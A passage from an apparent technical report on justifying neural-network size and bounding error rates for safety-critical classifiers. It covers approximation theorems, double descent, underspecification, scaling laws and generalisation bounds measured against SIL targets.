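The same kind of classifier then classified breast tumours as malignant or benign, using nine features of each sample. The scores of the malignant samples passed a test for normality. The observed error rate for these samples was 0.008, and the bound was 0.064, which is above the 0.05 that the earlier example allowed for software. The scores of the benign samples failed the test. The normal formula gave an error of 0.030 for these samples, but the observed rate was 0.045. The bound of 0.075 was above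 the observed rate, but Günther and Liggesmeyer regard this as luck and do not consider the figure reliable.

Even for normal scores, they describe the bound as an estimate, not a guarantee, because their derivation replaces an average over all the samples an engineer might have drawn with the value from the one sample at hand. This seems to do little harm, since the bound was too low in about 0.0006% of cases in simulations with normally distributed scores.

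The method is attractive for a network of unknown adequate size because it estimates the same two parameters, the mean and the spread of the score, whether the score comes from ten weights or ten million. But it assumes that the score is normally distributed, which is hard to justify for a network. A weighted sum of jointly normal inputs is itself normal, so a linear classifier with such inputs has a normal score. The output of a ReLU node is not normal, because the node turns every negative total into exactly zero. Adding up the outputs of many nodes may bring the score close to a normal distribution again, but mainly near the middle, and the dangerous mistakes are in the tail. Günther and Liggesmeyer leave open how close to normal a score has to be.

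### Why a network's parameters have no useful confidence limits

The engineer could instead treat the network itself as the formula and put confidence limits on its parameters. A network with one hidden layer of N nodes and d inputs has N(d + 2) parameters, since each node has d input weights, an offset and an output weight. As with the threshold classifier, the engineer would find an unfavourable limit for each parameter and add one γ per parameter.

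The number of terms is not the main obstacle. A collision-avoidance network of the kind described earlier has 21,105 parameters, so the sum would be α + 21,105γ. Keeping the second term at 0.025 would require a γ of about one in a million. For normally distributed estimates, the limits would then lie 4.7 standard errors from each estimate instead of 2.2, but more data could compensate by reducing the standard errors.

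More seriously, the parameters have no unique true values. Swapping two nodes in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. With ReLU, so does doubling a node's input weights and offset and halving its output weights. No number of examples can single out one of these settings, so it is unclear what a confidence interval for a particular weight should contain.

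It is also unclear which limit of a weight would be unfavourable. Raising the left mean always brings the left class closer to the threshold, but raising a weight in a hidden layer can correct the output for one input and spoil it for another. The engineer would have to search for the worst combination of values for thousands of parameters, and that combination could differ from input to input.

Finally, the threshold classifier had a known form with two parameters per class, but nobody knows what N is adequate for the network. If N is too small, even the best parameters give a wrong function, and limits around them are as misleading as limits around the line fitted to Anscombe's second data set.

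### Cybenko's theorem

Braband and Schäbe respond to the question of form with an approximation theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989. It concerns networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation function φ that approaches 0 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive ones. Let f be any continuous function on the cube [0,1]ᵈ, meaning that each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive number. Then there are a finite N and a set of weights and offsets for which

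|F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

The theorem carries over to other input sets that are closed and bounded, and later theorems cover ReLU.

This is a strong result because the error stays below ε at every input, not just on average. It justifies using a network as a general-purpose formula when the true one is unknown. However, it gives no value for N, because Cybenko's proof only derives a contradiction from the assumption that networks cannot approximate some continuous function. Braband and Schäbe ask for a "sufficiently large N" and suggest adding nodes until the results settle. This stopping rule needs its own justification.

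The restriction to a bounded input set is necessary. With a bounded φ, the output of a given network can never exceed some fixed value, so no such network can approximate even f(x) = x over all numbers. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, faced this restriction when they trained networks to imitate a controller. The set of possible inputs was not closed, so the theorem covered only closed parts of it. In a safety case, the theorem therefore places no limit on the error outside the operating domain.

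Continuity is harder to satisfy for a classifier, because its correct output jumps from 0 to 1 between classes. If there is a gap between the classes, a continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 inside it and be correct on both sides. If the classes touch, no continuous function is correct everywhere. Cybenko also proved a weaker result for this case, that a network can be accurate everywhere except in a region of arbitrarily small volume. That region can still have a high probability, because many of the inputs in service may fall in it. Braband and Schäbe consider continuity the most limiting assumption and think a developer can justify it only for a particular application.

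*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the distance between two classes is zero and inputs can be numbers of unlimited precision, no algorithm, neural network or otherwise, can classify every input correctly. This limit disappears when the inputs are rounded to a fixed grid, as they are in any digital system.

Cybenko's theorem does not imply that training will find the right weights, either. Boche and colleagues also prove that for any training algorithm, any number of examples and almost any architecture, there is some network with that architecture whose function the algorithm fails to reproduce exactly, whichever examples it receives. So even a developer who knew the right architecture could not count on recovering the exact function.

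This limit is less serious for safety purposes because a safety argument allows for some error. Boche and colleagues show that, for any fixed tolerance and number of examples, there is an algorithm that matches all the examples to within the tolerance. They built it for the proof and do not expect it to be efficient in practice. Its guarantee also covers only the training examples, which a lookup table would match just as well, whereas a safety case needs a bound on the error for new inputs.

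### Theorems that give a size

Other approximation theorems do relate the error to the number of nodes. Andrew Barron proved the best-known of these in 1993. It considers a target function f on a ball of radius r and describes f by a number C, which measures how strongly the function oscillates. To find C, one breaks f down into waves, multiplies the strength of each wave by its frequency and adds up the results. For every N there is then a network with N nodes whose mean squared error is at most

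(2rC)²/N

Suppose r = 1 and the safety argument requires a root-mean-square error of 0.01, which is a mean squared error of 0.0001. If C = 10, then N = 20²/0.0001, or 4 million nodes. If C = 100, the formula gives 400 million. With two inputs, each node has four parameters, so these networks would have 16 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

The designer cannot choose between these figures without knowing C, which is a property of the unknown target. In a classification task, C depends partly on the gap between the classes, because C is at least as large as the steepest slope of f. A function that rises from 0 to 1 across a gap of width 0.1 must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere, and a gap of 0.01 requires a slope of at least 100. The designer of a sign detector would therefore need to know how close an image with a sign can come to an image without one.

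Barron's bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the boundary between two classes is a straight line, a single node with large weights is enough, however narrow the gap, but the bound has to hold for every function with the same C, including much more complicated ones. A designer who followed it might build a network thousands of times larger than necessary, and could not tell without knowing the shape of the boundary.

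The bound also applies only to the average error. A mean squared error of 0.0001 could mean an error of 1, the full difference between the two classes, on one input in 10,000. If these errors were dangerous, they alone would reach the SIL 4 limit for failures on demand. The average, like a failure probability, depends on the pattern of use.

For smooth functions, some results limit the largest error instead. *Approximating smooth functions by deep neural networks with sigmoid activation function* (Langer, 2018) considers functions with smoothness p, roughly the number of derivatives they have. A suitable network with W weights can approximate such a function of d inputs with an error of order W^(−p/d), so an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/p) weights. For p = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 10ᵈ, or a hundred weights for two inputs and ten billion for ten.

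These figures leave out the constants, which matter a great deal. Langer gives explicit formulas for the network's depth and width, but they contain a few constants that the theorem does not specify. If these constants all equal 1, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and neither the target nor its slopes exceed 1, the formulas give the following sizes for an error of 0.01 and p = 2.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Nodes per layer | Weights |
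|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2,408 | 46 million |
| 3 | 10 | 33,080 | 9.8 billion |
| 10 | 12 | 3 × 10¹³ | about 10²⁸ |

The collision-avoidance networks also have three inputs but only 21,105 parameters. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since those networks only have to reproduce a table at fixed grid points. Still, the difference suggests that the theorem is of little use for choosing a size. The error bound is also very sensitive to the target, and for the same network it would be 10⁸ times larger if the target's largest slope were 10 instead of 1.

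Mestres and colleagues also trained a controller network much smaller than the parameter count they quote. That count is of order ε^(−km) for a controller with m control inputs and k constraints, such as keeping clear of an obstacle. With two of each and ε = 0.01, it is of order 100 million. The network they trained for that case had four layers of 64 nodes, or about 13,000 parameters. From the starting points they tried, it steered the simulated system safely past the obstacles to a point near, but not exactly at, its destination. Mestres and colleagues state that such a network is not guaranteed to stay close to the true controller or to satisfy the constraints everywhere.

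These theorems all give sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so they cannot show that a smaller network is inadequate. If the developer can justify a value for C or for the smoothness, the theorems could support a claim that a very large network can represent the target, but they could not show that training has found the right parameters.

### The challenge of two classes in the plane

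Braband and Schäbe end their paper with an open problem that is one step harder than the threshold classifier problem. A developer receives n points in the plane, each belonging to one of two classes. The developer has some control over n and may use any classification method, including a neural network, but does not know the model behind the data. The decision is safety-related and has a required SIL. Under which assumptions can the developer make a safety argument that satisfies a standard such as IEC 61508, and how can anyone check those assumptions in practice?

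In 2021 Siemens turned this into a student competition. An assessor chooses a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution, then draws n points from the distribution. Points in S are labelled red and all others green, so the labels are all correct and the classes do not overlap. A safety expert must provide a classifier and an upper bound on the probability that it will misclassify the next point. Calling a red point green is dangerous, as with a traffic light, while the opposite mistake only causes delay or cost. The expert must state and justify every assumption, and the approach should scale to more than two inputs.

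Finding the pattern is usually easy, since people can often see it in a plot. The difficulty is that a sample can miss part of the pattern. Suppose S includes a small red island in an otherwise green area, and one point in 1,000 falls in the island. The chance that a sample of 1,000 points misses the island is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A network trained on such a sample could classify every point in it correctly and still be dangerously wrong on one new point in 1,000. The expert could assume that S has no islands below a certain size, but would then have to justify that assumption for traffic lights.

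The competition's target was at most one dangerous misclassification in 1,000, and 32 teams submitted entries. None gave a theoretical argument that met the target. In more than half of cases, the error on fresh data was worse than the team's own estimate. Neural networks did well in practice, but so did older and simpler methods.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) uses the same problem to demonstrate a method that does not need a formula for the boundary. It divides the square into small cells, estimates from the data how likely a new point is to fall in each cell, and combines this with an evaluation of the network's robustness. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) develops templates for safety arguments from a similar reliability model. The method replaces the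 assumption about the boundary with assumptions about the density of the inputs and how the network behaves within a cell. It also requires much more computation as inputs are added. In the example, each cell has an area of 0.000016, so about 62,500 cells cover the square. With ten inputs, there would be about 10²⁴ cells of the same width.

Braband and Schäbe (2022) argue that testing or operating experience can support only low levels such as SIL 1, and that higher levels will usually require an analytical model of the data. The model has to describe at least part of the process that generates the data. They expect this to be easier for sensor data, where physics gives the measurements a known structure, and for classifiers that are easier to explain than a neural network.

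## Choosing the number of parameters and justifying the choice

Since the approximation theorems give no usable size, developers find one by experiment. Drews's German thesis on the statistics of very large networks, *Zur statistischen Analyse überparametrisierter tiefer neuronaler Netze trainiert durch Gradientenabstieg* (2025), describes the search for an architecture as slow and often done by trial and error. An assessor therefore cannot expect developers to derive the size, but can ask for a full record of the trials and judge whether they had good reason to stop the search when they did.

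### The size sweep

A developer usually starts from a published design that worked on a similar task, then runs a sweep, training networks of several depths and widths on the same data. Because training begins from random parameters, each combination of depth and width needs several runs with different random starts. Four depths, four widths and five starts make 80 trained networks. The developer compares them on validation data (in the machine-learning sense) and keeps one.

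Many developers then prune the network. They delete the weights that contribute least, typically those closest to zero, and train the rest a little longer. Other forms of compression store each weight with fewer digits. Both methods reduce the computing resources the network needs, but they also change the function it computes. Suppose that the original and the pruned network each misclassify 100 of 10,000 test images. The two sets of 100 may not overlap, in which case pruning has corrected 100 errors and introduced 100 new ones. The new errors may be more harmful than the old ones, even though the two networks have the same score.

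| Step | What an assessor should ask for |
|---|---|
| Published design | The original task, and how its inputs and permitted error differ from the new ones |
| Sweep | Every size tried, including failures, and the reason for the limits of the range |
| Random starts | The result of every run, not just the best or the average |
| Comparison | The selection rule, written down beforehand, and evidence that the final test data stayed out of it |
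| Pruning or compression | Tests of the compressed network itself, and a list of inputs whose answers changed |

### Enlarging one layer until the results converge

Braband and Schäbe would replace much of the sweep with a rule. The developer uses a single hidden layer and finds the number of nodes N "by a convergence criterion as known from calculus". They argue that one layer is enough because a large one can approximate any function a deeper network computes. The rule is attractive because the developer has only one number to increase and a criterion for when to stop.

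In calculus, however, a sequence converges only if, for every tolerance, all its terms from some point onwards stay within that tolerance of the limit. No finite number of terms can establish this. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, even though it is only about 7.5 after 1,000 terms and each further term adds less than 0.001. Engineers can rely on a stopping rule when they know how fast the error shrinks, for example that halving a step size divides the error by four. For a network, the known rates depend on properties of the target function, such as Barron's C, that the developer does not know.

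Cybenko's theorem also concerns the best network of each size, but a developer measures the network that training found. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) point out that when a network has far fewer parameters than examples, the outcome depends heavily on the random start, and a larger network may not fit the training data better. The measured error can therefore level off even though much better parameter values exist.

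A plateau can also be temporary. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier, ResNet18, at many widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With correct labels, the test error levelled off around the width at which the network could just fit every training image, then fell again for wider networks. A developer following the convergence rule might have stopped increasing the width at the plateau.

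Enlarging the network does not help if the data miss a region. If a sample contains no points from the red island in the earlier example, a network with 50 nodes and one with 5 million could both classify every available point correctly, and the error curve would be flat at zero.

The function a network learns may not settle even when its error does. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They used five models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random start, and the researchers measured how far apart their predictions were on 4,662 tokens. Early in training, the models became more alike, then moved apart. The larger ones slowly became more alike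 again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun, although their average error had fallen throughout. On rare tokens, the models disagreed more after training than before.

These results suggest that the rule should compare the networks' outputs on each input, across sizes and random starts, rather than their average errors. Large disagreements would show that the learned function still changes with size or random start. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it has settled, because networks trained on the same sample could all classify the missing island as green.

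### The rule against more parameters than examples

An older rule, that a model should have fewer parameters than data points, seems to offer at least an upper limit on size. Many statisticians adopted it because of overfitting. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points, including their measurement errors, and may swing wildly between them. Under this rule, an assessor could reject a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training images from those two numbers alone.

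Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the reasoning behind this rule. They trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The table shows results for networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

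| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 nodes | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 nodes | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The Inception network had 33 parameters per training image and could memorise pure noise, yet it classified 86% of new images correctly when trained on real labels. With the same number of parameters, its generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A network with three plain hidden layers had slightly more parameters than Inception but a gap of 48 points, so the number of parameters does not explain the differences between networks either. On ImageNet, which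 has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU nodes and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. These experiments used 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 parameters would be enough. This is a rare case in which a developer can calculate a sufficient size in advance, but that size is only known to be sufficient for memorising the examples, and the developer cannot use it to predict how the network will perform on new inputs.

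### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues examined what happens as a network grows past the point where it can memorise its data. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer, as Braband and Schäbe propose, on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. As they added nodes, the test error fell, rose, and then fell again, a pattern they named double descent. The error peaked where the network could just fit the training data, at about 40,000 parameters (4,000 examples times ten outputs), or roughly 50 nodes.

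Their explanation is that a network at this threshold has hardly any freedom in how it fits the data, so the function it learns has to bend sharply to reach every example. A larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find one of the smoother ones. This would explain why the old rule works for models near the threshold and fails for much larger ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks, most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong. They also showed that the position of the peak depends on more than the parameter count. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error, and they expect the peak when this number is close to the number of examples available. Longer training raises the effective model complexity, so a network can pass through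 the peak during a single run.

More data can also move the peak. In a translation task, some networks did worse with 4.5 times as many training sentences, because the extra data brought them closer to the threshold. A manufacturer who adds images of snow-covered signs and retrains at the old size should not assume that this size is still suitable. Retraining networks of neighbouring sizes would be an easy way to check.

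However, double descent is of limited use for choosing a network's size. Nakkiran and colleagues note that it often disappears if the developer stops training at the best moment, although they found one exception. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the effect generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent is useful here mainly because it shows that an assessor can't reject a network just for having more parameters than training examples.

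### Effective instead of nominal parameter count

If the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, another measure might do better. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a very flexible model can generalise well as long as it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data. The example is a high-order polynomial fitted with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the order of its term. If the data lie on a line, the fit is a line, however many coefficients are available. Wilson thinks large networks have a similar bias and that adding parameters strengthens it.

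One way to measure this is effective dimensionality,

N_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction of parameter space, and the analyst chooses the constant α. A direction counts as nearly one parameter if the loss curves sharply along it, and as nearly none if the loss is flat. With curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 and α = 1, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.01 = 1.91, so three nominal parameters count as about two. In the experiments Wilson reports, effective dimensionality rose up to the double descent threshold and then fell along with the test error.

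A developer can calculate N_eff only after training, so it cannot be used to choose a starting size. Two networks that behave identically can also have different values of N_eff, because rescaling a ReLU node's weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged still changes the curvatures. Wilson acknowledges this weakness of measures based on flatness, and says that why larger networks tend towards simple solutions is an open question.

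Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to the appeal to simplicity itself. Classical theory proves that error on training data is a good guide to error on new data if the whole class of functions available to the algorithm has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one function that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such simplicity with good results on new data. What counts as simple also depends on the language of description. The functions sin(ax) have a single parameter a, but with a suitable a they can split arbitrarily large sets of well-chosen points into two classes in any way, so parameter counts can understate complexity as well as overstate it.

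Wilson does cite theorems about individual functions, which give tighter bounds when the trained network compresses to a small file. The bounds hold for any compression method fixed in advance, including one that gives short descriptions to functions most people would call complicated. They can support a claim about a particular network, but they do not show that simplicity as such makes a network reliable. Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to be right on that narrower point.

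Other attempts to settle the matter are incomplete. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention 2023 work by Alicia Curth and others in which counting effective parameters turned double descent back into the classical U-shaped curve for several older methods, but that work did not cover deep networks. Drews proves that certain networks with far more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent without any penalty on complexity, approach the target function as the number of examples grows. This result is stronger than an approximation theorem because it includes training. But it concerns the average squared error, and long-run convergence is not enough by itself to determine how large the error will be for a network trained on 50,000 images.

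### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) shows why finding an adequate size does not determine what the network will do. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different functions that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

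This can happen even with two parameters and the correct formula. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the data. For example, β = 0.5 per day with D = 4 days and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. Yet about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 36% in the second. Changing the number of parameters would not help, because the missing information is about later stages of the epidemic.

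D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and accuracy on the standard images did not predict which copies would do best on the pixelated ones. Even on the standard images, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time.

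A larger classifier trained on more data was more accurate, and its copies disagreed on fewer standard images (6.4%). But the copies' accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on standard images.

A similar effect appeared in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten versions of the system differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera does not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007).

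An adequate size therefore ensures only that the architecture contains at least one good enough function, alongside many others that the available tests may not distinguish from it. For the aircraft sign detector, evidence that a design of a certain size works does not show that the trained copy in the aircraft works. The developer has to test that copy, and should include conditions within the operating domain that the training data cover poorly, such as snow, glare or a different camera.

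### Scaling laws

The most successful empirical answer to the size question comes from large language models. Developers train many smaller models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger one before they build it. The best-known formula of this kind is the "Chinchilla" law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, re-estimated its constants in 2024 from data in the original plots:

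L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which is the average over tokens of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

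With a trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.26 for a billion parameters, 2.06 for 10 billion and 1.97 for 100 billion. A developer can also solve it for N to find that a loss of 2.00 requires about 41 billion parameters, and that no number of parameters is enough to reach 1.90 without more data. This is much closer to a sizing formula than anything in the approximation theorems. An assessor can also test it by comparing the large model's loss with a prediction the developer recorded before training.

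The constants apply only to one family of models and one kind of text, so the developer of a sign detector would have to run separate experiments. They are also uncertain, since the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published give less than half the size for a loss of 2.00. Developers mostly use such laws to find the best size for a given computing budget, which does not show whether that size is safe enough.

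For a safety case, the main limitation is that L is an average. Suppose one token in a million decides whether an answer is dangerous, and the model's probability for the correct token in those cases falls from 90% to 0.005%. The loss on those tokens rises from about 0.1 to 10, but the average rises by only 0.00001. The two sets of constants disagree by several hundredths about the loss of a model with 10 billion parameters, so a change this small would go undetected. A larger model could match its predicted loss exactly and still make the dangerous error more often than a smaller one.

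Fehlauer and colleagues observed growing disagreement on rare tokens, which shows that an average can hide what happens in unusual cases. To predict a rate of dangerous errors, a developer would have to define those errors, measure their rate at several sizes and fit a separate curve. If the permitted rate is one in a million, even the smallest model in the series would need millions of test cases. The curve also might not continue in the same way beyond the sizes tested.

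### Signs of a badly justified size

An assessor should be suspicious if results vary widely between runs. Suppose that networks trained from five random starts make dangerous errors at rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.9% and 1.5%, and the developer submits one of the first two. The choice of run has then affected the result more than the choice of size, and retraining may produce a much worse network. A narrow spread on ordinary validation data is only mildly reassuring, since the copies of ResNet-50 varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones.

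It is also a bad sign if the best network is at the edge of the sweep. If a developer tries widths from 25 to 200 and 200 does best, the results don't justify stopping at 200. The collision-avoidance sweep handled depth better, because it continued past the depth where results began to worsen. However, because of double descent, error that rises with size may fall again in still larger networks. A single run with a much larger network would help to rule that out.

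The most misleading mistake is to select the network using the final test data. Suppose that all 80 networks in a sweep have a true dangerous error rate of 0.1%, and that the test set contains 1,000 relevant images. Each network then has a 37% chance of making no dangerous errors on the test. If the networks' errors are independent, about 29 of the 80 will make none, and the developer can submit one of these with a measured error rate of zero. A larger sweep makes it more likely that some network will score zero, without making any of the networks safer. On 10,000 fresh images, the chosen network would make about ten dangerous errors on average.

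## Bounding errors on new inputs from the training results

If we pick the best of 80 networks by their scores on one data set, the winner's score is likely to be partly luck. Training makes the same kind of choice on a far larger scale. It picks one parameter setting from all those the architecture allows, based on performance on the training examples. Generalisation bounds from statistical learning theory limit how far the error on new inputs can exceed the training error. The simplest of these bounds depends explicitly on the number of parameters.

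### Counting the possible networks

Take a single network whose parameters somebody fixed without looking at the data. Its true error is the probability that it gives a wrong answer to a new input, and its training error is the share of the n examples it gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the training error is too low by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

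With 1,000 examples, the chance of an underestimate of 0.05 or more is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

An engineer cannot apply this directly to a trained network, because training chose the network after seeing the examples. The argument therefore has to cover every network that training could have returned. If there are P parameters of b bits each, there are 2^(Pb) settings. The chance that at least one of them looks too good by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2^(Pb)·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

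true error ≤ training error + √[(P·b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The term P·b·ln 2 is the logarithm of the number of candidates. The term ln(1/δ) grows slowly as the required confidence increases, from 3 at 95% confidence to 21 at 99.9999999%. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about the target function or the training algorithm, but the examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

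For a collision-avoidance network with 21,105 parameters of 32 bits, P·b is 675,360 and the first term is about 468,000. With n = 53,792 and 95% confidence, the margin is the square root of 468,127/107,584, or about 2.1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, because Christensen and colleagues trained these networks on every possible input, so there are no new inputs. The table repeats the calculation for the smallest and largest networks in their sweep.

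| Parameters | Margin with 53,792 samples | Samples for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 880 | 0.43 | 98 million |
| 21,105 | 2.1 | 2.3 billion |
| 243,005 | 7.1 | 27 billion |

The number of samples required is almost exactly proportional to the number of parameters. Finding the size by trial increases that number very little. A developer who tries 20 architectures and keeps one has to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(20/δ), which is larger by only about 3.

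The bound is tighter if the network makes no training errors. A network whose true error exceeds ε gets all n examples right with probability less than e^(−nε), and the same counting argument gives a margin of (P·b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. A network with 21,105 parameters would have to get 47 million training examples right, with no errors, to reach a margin of 0.01, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band, and 4.7 billion to reach 0.0001, the upper limit of the SIL 4 band.

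### VC dimension

Counting parameter settings overcounts, because many settings give the same answers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed a different measure in 1971, now called the VC dimension. For an architecture that answers yes or no, it is the largest number of points that the architecture can label in every possible way, given suitable parameters. A straight line in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways if they are not in a line, but it cannot separate any set of four points in every way, so its VC dimension is 3.

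In the form that EASA prints in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, the generalisation gap for a VC dimension d is less than

√[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

The bound no longer depends on the number of bits, but the gain is small. If d equalled the number of parameters, 21,105, a margin of 0.01 would require 2.6 billion samples, slightly more than before. For deep networks, d may be larger still. Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2019 that the VC dimension of ReLU networks can grow roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers.

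A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has to hold whatever the labels are, and no refinement of the formula can remove this limit. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained had a gap of 90 percentage points on random labels and 14 on true ones, so a valid bound of this type must allow for a gap of about 90 points in both cases. The bound also gets looser with every added parameter, although double descent shows that the actual error may fall. A tighter bound has to take account of the particular network that training returned.

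### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do this with two probability distributions over the parameter settings. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer chooses one, the prior, before seeing the data, and the other, the posterior, after training. A quantity K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In a common version of the bound, which goes back to David McAllester's work of 1999,

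average true error ≤ average training error + √[(K + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

where the averages run over networks drawn at random from the posterior. If the prior treats all 2^(Pb) settings as equally likely and the posterior is a single setting, K equals P·b·ln 2, which leads back to almost the same counting bound.

A better choice is to give every parameter a bell curve of spread s, centred on its starting value in the prior and on its trained value in the posterior. K is then the sum of the squared changes in the parameters divided by 2s². If each of 21,105 parameters moves by a tenth of s, K is 106, and the margin for 53,792 samples is 0.033. If each moves by s, K is 10,553 and the margin is 0.31. A larger s reduces K but puts more noise on the trained parameters, which raises the average training error. The bound is therefore tight for networks of any size whose answers hardly change when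 noise is added to their parameters.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published what researchers usually count as the first successful error bound for a modern network. They trained a network with about 471,000 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Their bound on the error was 16%, and the measured error was about 3%. The counting bound for the same network gives a margin of nearly 1,000%. Still, 16% is above the 10% that SIL 1 allows, and the task is far easier than finding signs.

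In 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues brought the limit for digit recognition below 2% by using part of the data to choose the prior. This would fit within SIL 1 but not SIL 2. The limit is tighter because a prior chosen this way is closer to the final network. The closer it is, the less K contributes and the more the remaining data act as an ordinary held-out test, whose result does not depend on P.

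Khoat Than and Dat Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that most of these bounds hold only for stochastic networks, which draw their parameters at random from the posterior. An aircraft maker would want to install the frozen network at the centre of the posterior, which the bound does not cover. If it installed the stochastic network instead, the detector could give two different answers for the same image.

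### Compression bounds

If a developer can describe the trained network in C bits, using a code fixed before training, then C replaces P·b in the counting bound. Few networks have such short descriptions, so training is choosing from a small set, which is less likely to contain a network that does well on the training data only by chance.

If the network still works with its 21,105 parameters stored at 2 bits each, C is 42,210 and the margin falls from 2.1 to 0.52. A margin below 1 makes the bound "non-vacuous", but 0.52 is still useless for a safety case. To reach 0.01 with the same 53,792 samples, the developer would have to describe the whole network in 11 bits. A million samples would allow 284 bits, about 35 characters of plain text.

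A "non-vacuous" error bound for a large image classifier can still be very weak. In 2018 Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed a network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and proved that its error was at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for blind guessing. This was an advance in theory, since earlier bounds for networks of this size had been above 100%, but 96.5% is almost ten times what SIL 1 allows.

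Than and Phan object that a compression bound covers the compressed network and may not hold for the original. This matters less in engineering than in theory, because the developer can install the compressed version. All the other evidence must then refer to that version too. Another EASA objective, LM-06, already requires applicants to document pruning and similar changes and assess how they affect behaviour.

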